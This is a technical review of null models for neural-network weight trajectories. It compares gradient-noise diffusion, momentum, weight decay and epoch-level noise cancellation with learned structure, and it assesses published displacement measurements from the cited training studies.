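# Null models for weight trajectories: telling gradient-noise diffusion from learned structure

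## What a weight trajectory records and what a null model tests

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts the weights at random values and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The weight trajectory is the sequence of values the weights take during training. Some of the weights' movement reflects what the network learns from its data, some comes from randomness in the training procedure, and some comes from rules in the procedure that move the weights whatever the data contain. A null model is a process that lacks the effect of interest. Researchers use it to work out what a measurement on the trajectory would look like without that effect.

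Such a default is most clearly needed late in training, when the weights keep moving although the loss has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard image classifiers that had finished training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. Each step covered about the same distance as the one before, and the squared distance from the starting checkpoint kept growing as a power of the number of steps. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, over two trillion tokens (word fragments) of training at a constant learning rate. At positions where Python's grammar largely decides the next token, the loss stayed flat in 20 of 24 series from 84 billion tokens to the end, and fell in none.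 The weights of the one layer Wilam tracked still kept moving.

So displacement from initialization, the Euclidean distance between the current weights and the starting ones, can grow with no gain in performance. But the movement may still change how the model works while the loss is flat. Wilam also removed the neurons that responded most to a given Python construct and compared the effect with removing a random set. The median extra loss over 16 constructs was 0.25 nats (the unit of the loss) at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 nats at the end. The intervals around both medians are wide, but the model may well have come to rely more on those neurons while its loss stayed flat.

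### The parts of a training step

In each step the network processes a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data, and the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that sample rises fastest. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, then moves roughly the opposite way. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer in common use, Kunin and colleagues write the step in two lines:

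vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ − ĝ(θₖ) − λθₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηvₖ₊₁

Here θₖ holds all the weights after k steps, and ĝ is the mini-batch gradient. The learning rate η sets the step length. Momentum, with coefficient β, carries part of the previous velocity v into the next step, and weight decay, with coefficient λ, pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also rescale each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. As a result, Wilam notes, a step moves each weight by about η, whatever the size of its gradient.

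The mini-batch gradient ĝ is the sum of the average gradient g over the whole training set and the gradient noise, ĝ − g. Kunin and colleagues model this noise as Gaussian with mean zero and a covariance inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise. They treat the Gaussian form as an assumption and cite work that disputes it on the grounds of heavy tails and dependence between batches. Directed motion is movement that follows the average gradient, and diffusion is the undirected movement that the noise causes.

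This split is exact for a single gradient but harder to maintain over a run. Momentum spreads the effect of each noisy gradient over many later steps. With β = 0.9, a gradient's total effect on the weights is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its immediate effect. Successive steps are therefore correlated even if the noise in successive batches is independent. The average gradient also depends on the current weights, which earlier noise has shifted. If noise pushes the weights up the side of a valley in the loss, the average gradient brings them back down, and that return counts as directed motion although nothing new has been learned. Adding up the average gradients along a noisy path therefore does not recover the path of a noise-free run.

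### Two meanings of "drift"

In physics, "drift" means directed motion, as opposed to diffusion. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the word this way in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small networks on a classification task with 12 binary inputs and compared the mean of the mini-batch gradients with their standard deviation. For roughly the first 350 epochs (passes through the data), which they called the drift phase, the mean was much larger. Fluctuations between batches then dominated in what they called the diffusion phase. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) also uses "drift" in the physical sense, for the gradient matrix averaged over the data set.

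In much of the other literature, "drift" means nearly the reverse. The "neutral drift" of *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) is unbiased wandering, like a random walk, along directions that do not affect the loss. Wilam's "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where it means a change in which neurons carry a representation while behaviour stays the same. That term describes an outcome and leaves the cause open. A reader who sees "the weights drift" has to find out which meaning the writer intends.

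Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also claimed that diffusion compresses the network's internal representation of its input. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) calls the matching of gradient phases to learning phases "rather bold", and objects that the account does not rigorously explain how a network can absorb the added noise and still generalize. A simpler objection is that fluctuations much larger than the mean gradient in a single batch need not dominate over thousands of steps, because noise from different batches partly cancels while a steady average gradient adds up.

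*Dynamical stability and chaos* tests for diffusion by plotting each weight's net displacement against the total distance it travelled. A diffusing weight should travel a long way in total but end up near its starting point. In the trajectory examined, net displacement rose linearly with total distance, and no weight combined a long path with a small displacement. This is evidence against neutral drift in that network, though it comes from only one trajectory.

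### Four matrices with different spectra

Many statistics in this field are spectral. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts, in descending order, are its singular values. Principal components are a closely related way to describe a cloud of points. The first is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to those before it. One can compute both for several matrices built from the same training run.

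| Matrix | Size | Contents | What one dominant singular value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix W | m × n | A layer's current weights | The layer amplifies one input direction far more than the rest |
| Accumulated update ΔW = Wₜ − W₀ | m × n | The layer's total change since the start | The change acts mainly on one input direction and feeds one output direction |
| Displacement matrix | T × mn | One row for each of T checkpoints, holding Wₜ − W₀ written out as a single long vector | The run stayed close to one line in weight space |
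| Gram matrix of recent updates | w × w | Inner products between the last w one-step changes | Recent steps lie along a common line |

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, uses all four on small transformers that learn modular arithmetic. To build the displacement matrix, Xu saves each 128 × 128 attention matrix every 100 steps, flattens its difference from W₀ into a vector of 16,384 entries, and subtracts the column means. The PC1 share is σ₁² divided by the sum of the σᵢ². To build the Gram matrix, Xu uses a rolling window of ten consecutive updates. Xu warns that W, the displacement matrix and the Gram matrix are "fundamentally different matrices with different spectra".

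Two made-up cases show how far the results can diverge. Suppose a layer moves in a straight line from W₀ towards W₀ + R, where R is a matrix of random numbers. The path is low-dimensional, since every row of the displacement matrix is a multiple of the same vector and the PC1 share is therefore 100%. But the accumulated update is a multiple of R, so it has the broad spectrum of a random matrix. Now suppose that every change to the layer has the same output direction u but the input direction varies, so that Wₜ − W₀ = uaₜᵀ for a changing vector aₜ. The accumulated update is low-dimensional, since it always has a single nonzero singular value, but the trajectory can spread over as many principal components as aₜ has dimensions.

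The displacement at step 1,100 is the displacement at step 1,000 plus the next 100 updates, so the rows of the displacement matrix overlap, while the one-step updates used to compute the Gram matrix do not. In a high-dimensional random walk with independent, equal noise, the recent steps are nearly perpendicular and the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix are nearly equal, but the displacements still have a dominant first component.

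Most of what an update does is hard to see in the spectrum of the weight matrix W. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small update barely changes the large ones. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, tested this on seven pairs of language models, each a base model and its developer's instruction-tuned version. The updates were 1–13% of the size of the weights. Neither the real update nor a random update of equal size changed the effective rank of W, a smooth count of the directions a matrix uses, by more than 0.5%. Yet on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from one of these pairs, the random update cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 60% to about 5%.

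For most questions about training, it is safer to subtract the initial matrix W₀, which is known exactly, from the trained W than to estimate a "noise part" from W. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) treats a trained W as random noise plus a simple signal, but only as a convenient model for its calculations. It does not claim that trained vision networks actually split this way.

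Notation also varies between papers. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) uses ΔW for the change made in one step, not for the accumulated update, and σ for the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses σ for the singular values of the window of updates. Those eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, so a ratio of 3 between singular values is a ratio of 9 between eigenvalues. Xu uses "displacement PCA" for an analysis of the rows of the displacement matrix and "displacement SVD" for an analysis of a single Wₜ − W₀.

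### How a null test works

Suppose the PC1 share of a run is 75%. To interpret this value, a researcher needs to know what share a process without learning would produce. They simulate such a process many times, matching it to the run in the respects the comparison should ignore (the number of weights, the number of checkpoints, perhaps the size of each step), and compute the PC1 share of each simulation. If the measured value falls far outside the simulated range, they reject the null model.

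Time-series analysts have long done this with what they call surrogate data. Theiler and Prichard, in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo Method for Hypothesis Testing*, distinguish two ways of making surrogates. One is to fit a model to the data and draw new samples from it. The other is to randomize the data directly while keeping chosen statistics at exactly their measured values. Both have counterparts for weights. Simulating a random walk with a noise level estimated from the run corresponds to the first method. Altaf did the equivalent of the second in one experiment, giving an update random directions but keeping its original singular values.

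Theiler and Prichard find that model fitting is safe only with a "pivotal" statistic, one whose distribution is the same for every process that the null hypothesis allows. If the null hypothesis is that ΔW has independent Gaussian entries of unknown variance, the largest singular value is not pivotal. It scales with the standard deviation of the entries, so a wrong estimate of the variance makes the test unreliable. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, does not depend on the variance. It still depends on the matrix's shape, so the null model has to match that shape.

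The meaning of a rejection depends on which properties of the data the researcher matches in the surrogates. *Constrained randomization of time series for hypothesis testing* warns that a test may pick up any accidental difference between surrogates and data, which the analyst may then mistake for the effect. In its simplest example, the surrogates are shuffled copies of the original series. If the original has different serial correlations from the copies, the analyst may conclude only that the values were not independent draws.

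The usual random-walk comparison for weights uses this simple kind of null model. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) compared the trajectories of ResNet50, an image classifier, with random walks whose steps shrank over time to match its training schedule. The classifier's path repeated its directions much more than the walks did, and the paper presents this as support for highly structured trajectories. Xu likewise found PC1 shares 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline. Both results rule out independent, equal noise. But momentum makes steps correlated, gradient noise is usually stronger in some directions than in others, and weight decay steadily pulls weights toward zero. A random walk without these properties can differ from a training run that has them, even if the run has learned no features.

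In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz arrange null hypotheses in a hierarchy, so that the surrogates share more and more properties with the data. A hierarchy for weight trajectories might start with independent noise of equal variance, then add the measured covariance of the gradient noise, then momentum, weight decay and the optimizer's rescaling. The last step might be real training on data with the relation to be learned removed. Each rejection rules out one more uninteresting explanation.

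Failure to reject the null model is also weak evidence. As *Review of Nonlinear Methods and Modelling* points out, it does not prove that the null model generated the data, and the statistic may be insensitive. For example, Altaf counted the singular values of a fine-tuning update that exceeded 1% of the largest and got 97% of the maximum possible count, against 99.6% for noise. By that measure the update looks almost random, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise.

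### Alternatives to noise

Once noise is ruled out, three explanations remain, and all three can be true of the same run: the optimizer or weight decay moved the weights, the network memorized its training examples, or it learned features that generalize.

Weight decay is the clearest example of the first. Xu trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1.0, using AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay directly to the weights. With these settings, decay alone multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. If the gradient were switched off, only about 5.5% of each initial weight would remain after 2,900 steps, which is about when Xu's networks had learned modular addition. The whole path would lie on the line from W₀ to zero, so its PC1 share would be exactly 100%, and the comparison would rule out any random walk even though no training example had been used.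 The accumulated update would be a scaled copy of −W₀, with the spectrum of a random matrix. Decay cannot be the only cause of the high PC1 shares in Xu's runs, because controls without it also had moderately high shares, but the random-walk comparison does not show how much it contributed. The choice of optimizer is another such influence. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) studies matrix factorization without weight decay and with the full gradient, which removes gradient noise, and the trajectories still differ between optimizers.

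Memorization is harder to distinguish from useful learning, because both follow the average gradient and lower the training loss. Memorization also counts as learned structure, since the change in weights depends on the relation between inputs and labels. In Xu's experiments, updates were more concentrated in the runs that only memorized. The ratio between the last singular value counted as signal in the ten-step window and the next one down averaged 2.83 in those runs, against 1.40 in the runs that later generalized. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) attributes such a difference to the highly aligned gradients of a model that keeps training on the same examples. The memorizing runs also lacked weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. It does show that a concentrated spectrum doesn't imply generalization.

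To show that a model has learned features that generalize, a researcher needs a control that keeps the training procedure but removes the generalizable pattern from the data. Altaf built one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the better of two answers. The control used the same prompts and answers but swapped the "better" and "worse" labels in a random half of the pairs. On unseen pairs, the model trained on the real labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and the control 51%, which is chance. The stable rank of the weight update, as a fraction of its maximum, was 0.053 for the real labels, 0.055 for the swapped ones and 0.436 for noise. Both updates were far more concentrated than noise, but only the model trained on the real labels had learned the preferences. Altaf does not know why the most concentrated update on this model, with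 a stable rank of 0.042, came from ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with its words in scrambled order.

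## How far noise alone should carry the weights

To judge whether a network has moved further than noise would take it, a researcher needs a null model in which only gradient noise moves the weights and the average gradient is zero. The simplest is a random walk on a flat loss surface, and its prediction depends on only four numbers.

### The flat random walk

Suppose the average loss is the same everywhere, so the average gradient is zero, and the optimizer is plain SGD without momentum or weight decay. Step k then moves the weights by −ηξₖ, where η is the learning rate and ξₖ is the gradient noise. If the gradients of single training examples have covariance matrix C, their average over a batch of B examples has covariance C/B. For examples drawn without repeats, the exact factor is 1/B − 1/N, where N is the size of the training set (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023, *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based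 Stochastic Gradient Descent*), but the difference is negligible for small batches. The expected squared length of a noise step is therefore η²·tr(C)/B, where the trace tr(C) is the sum of the variances of a single-example gradient's components.

The displacement after t steps is the sum of t such steps. Its squared length consists of the t squared step lengths plus the inner products between different steps. If the noise in different batches is independent, the inner products average to zero, which leaves

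E‖θₜ − θ₀‖² = η²·t·tr(C)/B

The root-mean-square displacement is η√(t·tr(C)/B). The mean squared displacement grows as t to the power 1, and this power is the diffusion exponent. With η = 0.1, B = 128, tr(C) = 100 and t = 10,000, each step is about 0.088 long. The weights travel about 884 in total but end up about 8.8 from where they started.

This formula depends only on the trace of C, so it holds however unevenly the noise is spread over directions. The scatter between runs also depends on the shape of C. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the squared displacement is √(2·tr(C²))/tr(C) times its mean. This ratio is about 0.14% if a million weights receive equal noise, but 20% if all the noise lies in 50 equally noisy directions. A null distribution simulated with equal noise in every weight can therefore have the right mean but be far too narrow.

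When the number of epochs is fixed, increasing the batch size B shortens the walk because each step is less noisy and there are fewer steps. Together, these effects make the displacement fall as 1/B. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, kept the covariance of the steps equal across batch sizes by raising the learning rate in proportion to √B. From their usual small batch of 128 to their large batch of 4,096, the learning rate rises by a factor of 5.7. The large-batch run still takes only 1/32 as many steps per epoch, so over the same number of epochs noise alone would carry it 1/5.7 as far.

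### Momentum and a decaying learning rate

Since momentum multiplies each gradient's total effect on the weights by 1/(1 − β), the root-mean-square displacement in runs much longer than 1/(1 − β) steps is

η/(1 − β) · √(t·tr(C)/B)

With momentum β = 0.9, the displacement of 8.8 in the example becomes 88. Kunin and colleagues derive a squared step length proportional to 1/(1 − β²), so each step is only 2.3 times as long as without momentum. Someone who measured that step length, about 0.20, and simulated a walk with independent steps would predict a displacement of 20, less than a quarter of the correct value. Momentum also raises the diffusion exponent above 1 for about the first 1/(1 − β) steps, because successive steps point in similar directions.

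If the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps replaces η²t. Kühn and Rosenow trained a small image classifier for 100 epochs of 1,000 steps each, multiplying the learning rate by 0.98 after every epoch. On a flat surface, noise would carry the weights as far in those 100,000 steps as in about 24,800 steps at the initial rate. Even if the schedule continued forever, the equivalent would never exceed about 25,250 steps, so the weights would move only a finite distance from their starting point despite the continuing gradient noise.

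### Adding a steady average gradient

Now let the average gradient be a constant vector g. It moves the weights by ηt‖g‖ in a straight line over t steps, and the mean squared displacement becomes

E‖θₜ − θ₀‖² = η²t²‖g‖² + η²·t·tr(C)/B

The two terms are equal after tr(C)/(B‖g‖²) steps, the crossover time, and directed motion dominates from then on. The learning rate cancels out, and so does momentum if the crossover time is much longer than 1/(1 − β) steps. If ‖g‖ = 0.1 in the running example, the crossover comes after about 78 steps. After 10,000 steps, directed motion contributes a distance of 100 and noise contributes 8.8.

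Yet in any single batch of this example, the noise is about nine times as large as the average gradient. If the noise in one batch is r times as large as the average gradient, it contributes more to the displacement than the gradient does for about the first r² steps. Hoffer and colleagues report that the mean step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the step's standard deviation, and they ignore the mean when they match steps between batch sizes. Ignoring it would be riskier for displacement over a whole run, because even at a ratio of 100, a steady gradient would move the weights farther than the noise after 10,000 steps.

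The crossover time is closely related to the gradient noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced to predict the batch size beyond which larger batches give diminishing returns. Its full definition weights both noise and gradient by the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is equal in all directions, this simplifies to tr(C)/‖g‖², the form given in *Masterful* (2022), a description of a training platform for computer vision. Dividing by B gives the crossover time in steps, so the simplified noise scale is the crossover time counted in training examples. In the running example it is 10,000, whatever the batch size.

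The average gradient changes direction as the weights move. If it holds one direction for only a few hundred steps before turning to an unrelated one, the straight stretches add up like the steps of a random walk, and over long times the displacement grows as √t. Noise-free training along a winding path can therefore also produce a diffusion exponent of 1.

### A walk with a pull towards a minimum

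Near a minimum of the loss, the average gradient pushes the weights back, and the push grows with distance. A random walk with a pull towards a centre proportional to the distance from it is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If the loss has the same curvature h in every direction, the offset x from the minimum follows

xₜ = (1 − ηh)xₜ₋₁ − ηξₜ

For a walk that starts at the minimum, this gives

E‖xₜ‖² = (η²·tr(C)/B) · (1 − (1 − ηh)²ᵗ) / (1 − (1 − ηh)²)

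At first the pull hardly matters and the distance grows as √t, as on a flat surface. After roughly 1/(2ηh) steps the pull balances the noise, and the distance levels off at about √(η·tr(C)/(2Bh)). If h = 0.01 in the running example, the walk slows after about 500 steps and stays about 2.0 from the minimum, whereas on a flat surface it would reach 8.8.

The walk's behaviour on the plateau depends on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, it crosses the minimum repeatedly. With many weights, each weight still crosses its value at the minimum, but at any moment some are close to it and others far away, so the sum of their squared distances from it hardly varies. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that such a walk wanders around a sphere of fixed radius. The probability of returning close to the minimum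 falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the paper's simulations of 3,000 steps in 30,000 dimensions, the walks settled at the predicted radius for several strengths of the pull towards the minimum.

Displacement also depends on where the run starts. A run that resumes from a checkpoint already on the sphere moves away from that checkpoint until the old and new offsets from the minimum are perpendicular, so its displacement levels off at √2 times the radius. A run that starts far outside the sphere approaches it exponentially, and most of its displacement is directed motion. A plateau in displacement does not show that noise is the cause, because gradient descent without noise also stops moving when it reaches a minimum. Averaging the weights over many steps could locate the centre, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find that this helps only when the average covers much more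 time than the walk takes to reach the sphere.

Real loss surfaces curve more in some directions than in others, so displacement plateaus at a different level and time in each direction. The total displacement is a sum of curves that flatten one after another, and its diffusion exponent can therefore lie between 0 and 1 over a wide range of times without any new mechanism. After many steps, the low-curvature directions dominate because the walk is still spreading only in those directions.

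Momentum can also change the diffusion exponent. Kunin and colleagues model SGD with momentum as a particle moving on the loss surface, with mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β. In a direction with curvature h, with weight decay λ, the correlation between velocities at different times behaves like an oscillator with damping ratio (1 − β)/√(2η(1 + β)(h + λ)). In their model, strong damping keeps velocities positively correlated over many steps, which pushes the exponent above 1, while weak damping makes the correlations alternate between positive and negative, which can push it below 1. A larger learning rate weakens the damping and so lowers the exponent. They also assume that the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature there, so noise acts only in directions with a restoring force, which limits the displacement. An exponent above 1 can therefore describe only part of the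 run.

### A walk over barriers

Hoffer and colleagues proposed another null model, for the first phase of training at a high learning rate. It borrows from the physics of disordered materials, where physicists treat the landscape a particle moves through as random because it is too complicated to describe exactly. The model assumes that the loss is such a random surface, on which the difference in loss between two points typically grows as the distance between them to the power α/2. It also assumes that the steps are uncorrelated, so that gradient noise shakes the weights much as heat shakes a particle.

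To get a distance d from the start, the weights then have to pass barriers about as high as d^(α/2). Climbing a barrier by random kicks, or finding a way round it, takes a time that grows exponentially with its height, so t ~ exp(d^(α/2)). Solving for the distance gives

d ~ (log t)^(2/α)

With α = 2 the distance grows linearly in log t, and with α = 1 it grows as (log t)². Both are far slower than ordinary diffusion, in which distance grows as √t. Between step 1,000 and step 100,000, √t grows tenfold, while log t grows by two thirds.

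Hoffer and colleagues chose α = 2 because it fitted the distances they measured in training, and checked it separately on ResNet44, an image classifier. They moved the untrained network's weights along 1,000 random directions by distances of up to about 10, the largest displacement in their training runs. The typical change in loss grew in proportion to the distance, as α = 2 requires.

This check is weak evidence for barriers. Over short distances, any smooth loss changes in proportion to the distance moved because it has a slope. A tilted plane satisfies the α = 2 condition exactly but has no barriers. Weights on it would slide downhill, and their displacement would grow in proportion to t. The random directions also start from untrained weights, so they give little information about the surface along SGD's path.

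Logarithmic growth has at least one explanation that doesn't involve noise, which Hoffer and colleagues mention. In logistic regression on two classes that a plane can separate, the loss keeps falling as the weights get larger, but the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−w), where w is the length of the weight vector. Solving dw/dt = e^(−w) gives w ≈ log t. The weights settle in the direction that gives the widest margin between the classes, so this is directed motion that fits the data. To tell it from a random walk over barriers, one would have to compare runs with different batch orders and check whether the weights move in the same direction, as they would in logistic regression but not in a random walk.

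### Where real gradient noise departs from these models

All the models so far treat gradient noise as a fixed source of independent kicks. Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and Kühn and Rosenow review several experiments in which its covariance near a minimum was roughly proportional to the curvature of the loss. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, positions along a direction with curvature h and per-example noise variance c have variance ηc/(2Bh) when ηh is small. If c is proportional to h, the curvature cancels, and the walk spreads equally far in steep and shallow directions. When Kunin and colleagues continued to train ResNet-18, another image classifier, its path spread about equally in two directions, although the curvature was about six times greater in one of them.

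The noise also changes as the weights move. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on synthetic data that it could fit exactly, and its steps shrank exponentially during training. In such a model, each example's gradient is proportional to the error on that example, so the noise shrinks with the errors. A baseline that uses the noise measured at the start of this run would predict a random walk many times too long.

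Even a continuous-time diffusion equation that lets the noise vary with position has been proven to match SGD only under certain conditions. Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, point out that earlier proofs cover only a finite time. They extend the guarantee to unlimited time, but mainly for an average loss that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. For other losses, their guarantee covers a training time (learning rate η times steps) of order log(1/η). Neither guarantee covers long runs across flat directions, where it matters most whether noise or learning moved the weights.

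### Cancellation within an epoch

Most training programs shuffle the data, then use every example exactly once per epoch. If the weights change little during an epoch, each example's gradient stays about the same, so the average of the batch gradients is approximately the gradient over the whole training set. The batch noise therefore sums to close to zero over the epoch.

Hoffer and colleagues treat the correlation between batches as negligible, and for any one pair it is. With M batches per epoch, the correlation between two batches of the same epoch is −1/(M − 1), or about −0.001 when M = 1,000. But each batch has M − 1 partners, and together they cancel its variance completely. After j batches of an epoch, the mean squared displacement on a flat surface is

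η² · (tr(C)/B) · j(M − j)/(M − 1)

If batches are drawn without replacement and each example's gradient stays fixed, the displacement from noise peaks halfway through the epoch and returns to zero at the end. In the running example, with 1,000 batches per epoch, this displacement never exceeds about 1.4, however many epochs pass, whereas the formula for independent batches gives 8.8 after ten epochs. Any lasting diffusion has to come from the examples' gradients changing during the epoch.

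Kühn and Rosenow worked out the same effect for SGD with momentum near a minimum. Where the curvature exceeds 3(1 − β)/(ηM), the pull towards the minimum reverses a displacement long before the epoch ends, and the usual Ornstein–Uhlenbeck result holds. In flatter directions, the cancellation limits the spread, and the weights' variance is about η²M/(6(1 − β)²) times the variance of the batch noise, however small the curvature. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the weights should spread less in flatter directions, whereas the theory with independent batches predicts equal spread.

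They tested this on LeNet, a small image classifier with about 137,000 weights, by measuring how the weights moved along the 5,000 directions of greatest curvature over 20 epochs at the end of training. The correlations between batches matched the formula. In the flatter group of directions, the variance grew with curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1 and far from the 0 that independent batches would give. The fluctuations also behaved considerably differently when they switched the sampling method, which suggests that the sampling was the cause.

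However, Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract a steady motion of the weights to get these results. This motion was large compared with the noise and nearly straight over the 20 epochs. Their theory describes the fluctuations around it but doesn't explain the motion itself. They also warn that the motion's speed varies over longer spans, which could make the variance in flat directions larger than they predict.

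When a model reads its training text only once, the whole run is a single epoch, and the noise relative to that text still cancels by the end. The difference between that text and the wider source the developers drew it from remains in the average gradient, which the weights follow.

*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) also finds a qualitative difference between sampling batches independently and reshuffling the data. In its example, SGD moves towards the solution with the smallest weights under both methods. It keeps oscillating around that solution with independent batches, but the variance steadily falls with reshuffled data. Gradient descent with added artificial noise does not move towards the solution. Simulating the noise as random perturbations of the right size can therefore miss systematic movement that real mini-batches cause.

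### Noise-driven motion along a set of minima

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit its data in many ways, and its minima then form a connected surface of constant training loss. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain why zero-mean noise causes slow, systematic motion along this surface as well as diffusion.

A valley with two weights shows how this works. Let the loss be L(x, y) = ½h(x)y². Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and h(x) is the steepness of the valley walls at position x. Noise keeps knocking the weights up the walls, and the gradient keeps bringing them back. If v is the variance of the batch noise in y, this Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process gives y² an average value of ηv/(2h). The gradient along the valley is ½h′(x)y², which is zero on the valley floor but has the same sign on both walls. On average, therefore,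 each step moves x by

−η²·v·h′(x)/(4h(x))

The weights drift slowly towards the part of the valley where the walls are less steep, because kicks to the left and right cancel in y but not in y².

The speed is proportional to η², so the weights need on the order of 1/η² steps to cover a noticeable distance. Ordinary diffusion along the valley, with steps proportional to η, takes about as long. Li and colleagues prove that both effects survive in the limit of a small learning rate, and that which of them occur depends on the shape of the noise. Noise of equal strength in all directions produces both diffusion along the minima and systematic motion. Label noise, a fresh random error that the training program adds to the label at each step, has no component along the minima, so it produces only the systematic motion, which reduces the total curvature of the loss. If the valley widens at a constant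 rate, the mean squared displacement grows as t², so a diffusion exponent of 2 does not prove that the network is still fitting its data.

This is directed motion by the definitions used here, since the weights follow the average gradient at the points where noise has put them. The motion would stop without the noise, and it does not improve the fit to the training data, though it can still improve the model. Li and colleagues study a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, and the true rule uses only k of d inputs. SGD with label noise can recover the rule using on the order of k·ln d examples, whereas gradient descent without noise needs on the order of d examples when it starts from very large weights.

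Their proofs cover plain SGD as the learning rate approaches zero, and they leave momentum and Adam to later work. Motion along the valley also requires noise that persists at the minimum. With a squared-error loss and exactly fitted labels, every example's gradient is zero, so ordinary mini-batch noise vanishes and the motion stops.

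## Measured displacement in trained networks

In real networks, researchers have found displacement that comes close to each growth law the null models predict: √t, log t, a plateau and t. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured, and one can rarely infer the cause from the growth law alone.

### From the start of training

Hoffer and colleagues tracked ResNet44's distance from initialization on CIFAR-10 during the first phase of training, before the learning rate fell. The distance grew roughly as log t at every batch size. The slope was steepest at a batch size of 128 and shallower for larger batches. All runs lasted the same number of epochs, so those with small batches also took more steps and ended farther from initialization.

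"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) concluded that large-batch training generalizes worse because it takes too few steps to get far from the starting weights. Accuracy on held-out images was 92.8% with a batch size of 128 and 86.1% with 4,096. The large-batch run reached 93.1% when it was given as many steps as the small-batch run, a higher learning rate and a modified form of normalization. The number of steps clearly matters, but extra steps also give the network more time to learn, so the result does not show that distance itself helps.

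Distance from initialization combines early and late movement. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, measured the movement between two times instead:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w))²

Here n is the number of weights, and the waiting time t_w is the number of training steps before the measurement starts. They trained four image classifiers at a constant learning rate, in most cases until long after the network had fitted all its training data. While the loss was falling, the weights took longer to move a given distance the later the measurement began. Once the loss was close to zero, the curves for different waiting times nearly coincided when divided by the variance of the gradient noise at t_w. Over short intervals, Δ grew in proportion to t, as in an ordinary random walk. Their ResNet18 had not fully reached this phase when training ended,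 and the curves coincided less well in some deeper networks.

The slope of these curves is better evidence of diffusion than their overlap. Near zero loss, the average gradient and the noise can both shrink as the errors do, so dividing by the noise variance could also make the curves for steady directed motion overlap, but those curves would grow as t².

Baity-Jesi and colleagues also found evidence against the barriers that Hoffer and colleagues proposed. One network that Baity-Jesi's group trained had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units. It resembles a model that provably has no barriers if its hidden layer is large enough, yet it slowed with age like the others. Baity-Jesi's group attributes the slowing to a growing number of flat directions.

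In *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, Chen, Qu and Gong (2021) trained ResNets with 14 to 110 layers using plain SGD. In their main run, they trained the 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, or 24,000 steps, with a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.1. Within windows of 1,000 steps, they averaged the squared displacement over all starting times for each lag (the number of steps between two positions). Early in training, the diffusion exponent was below 1 at short lags and above 1 at longer ones. After step 21,000, they fitted a single exponent of 0.78.

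Chen and colleagues explain the early exponent by a rough, fractal-like loss surface, whose occasional steep gradients push the weights out of narrow minima. Directed motion is a simpler explanation. At a learning rate of 0.001 the early exponent was 2, the value for movement in a straight line, and it was also close to 2 in their own simulation on a smooth bowl. A mixture of directed motion and noise gives values between 1 and 2. They also report that the gradients have heavy tails, but they fitted one distribution to the gradients of many weights over many steps, and pooling Gaussian values with very different variances also produces heavy tails.

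The late exponent of 0.78 also summarizes a slope that varies with lag. When computed separately at each lag, the slope rose above 1 beyond 532 steps. An epoch in this run has about 49 steps. If the training program reshuffled the data every epoch, most of the batch noise would cancel over lags longer than an epoch, and slow directed motion would eventually dominate. The slope would then be low at first and high later, whatever the shape of the loss surface. In two of the networks, the early slope changed at a shorter lag as batches grew. This is expected if that lag depends on the length of an epoch, because larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch. Repeating the run with independently drawn batches would test this explanation.

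### After the loss has stopped falling

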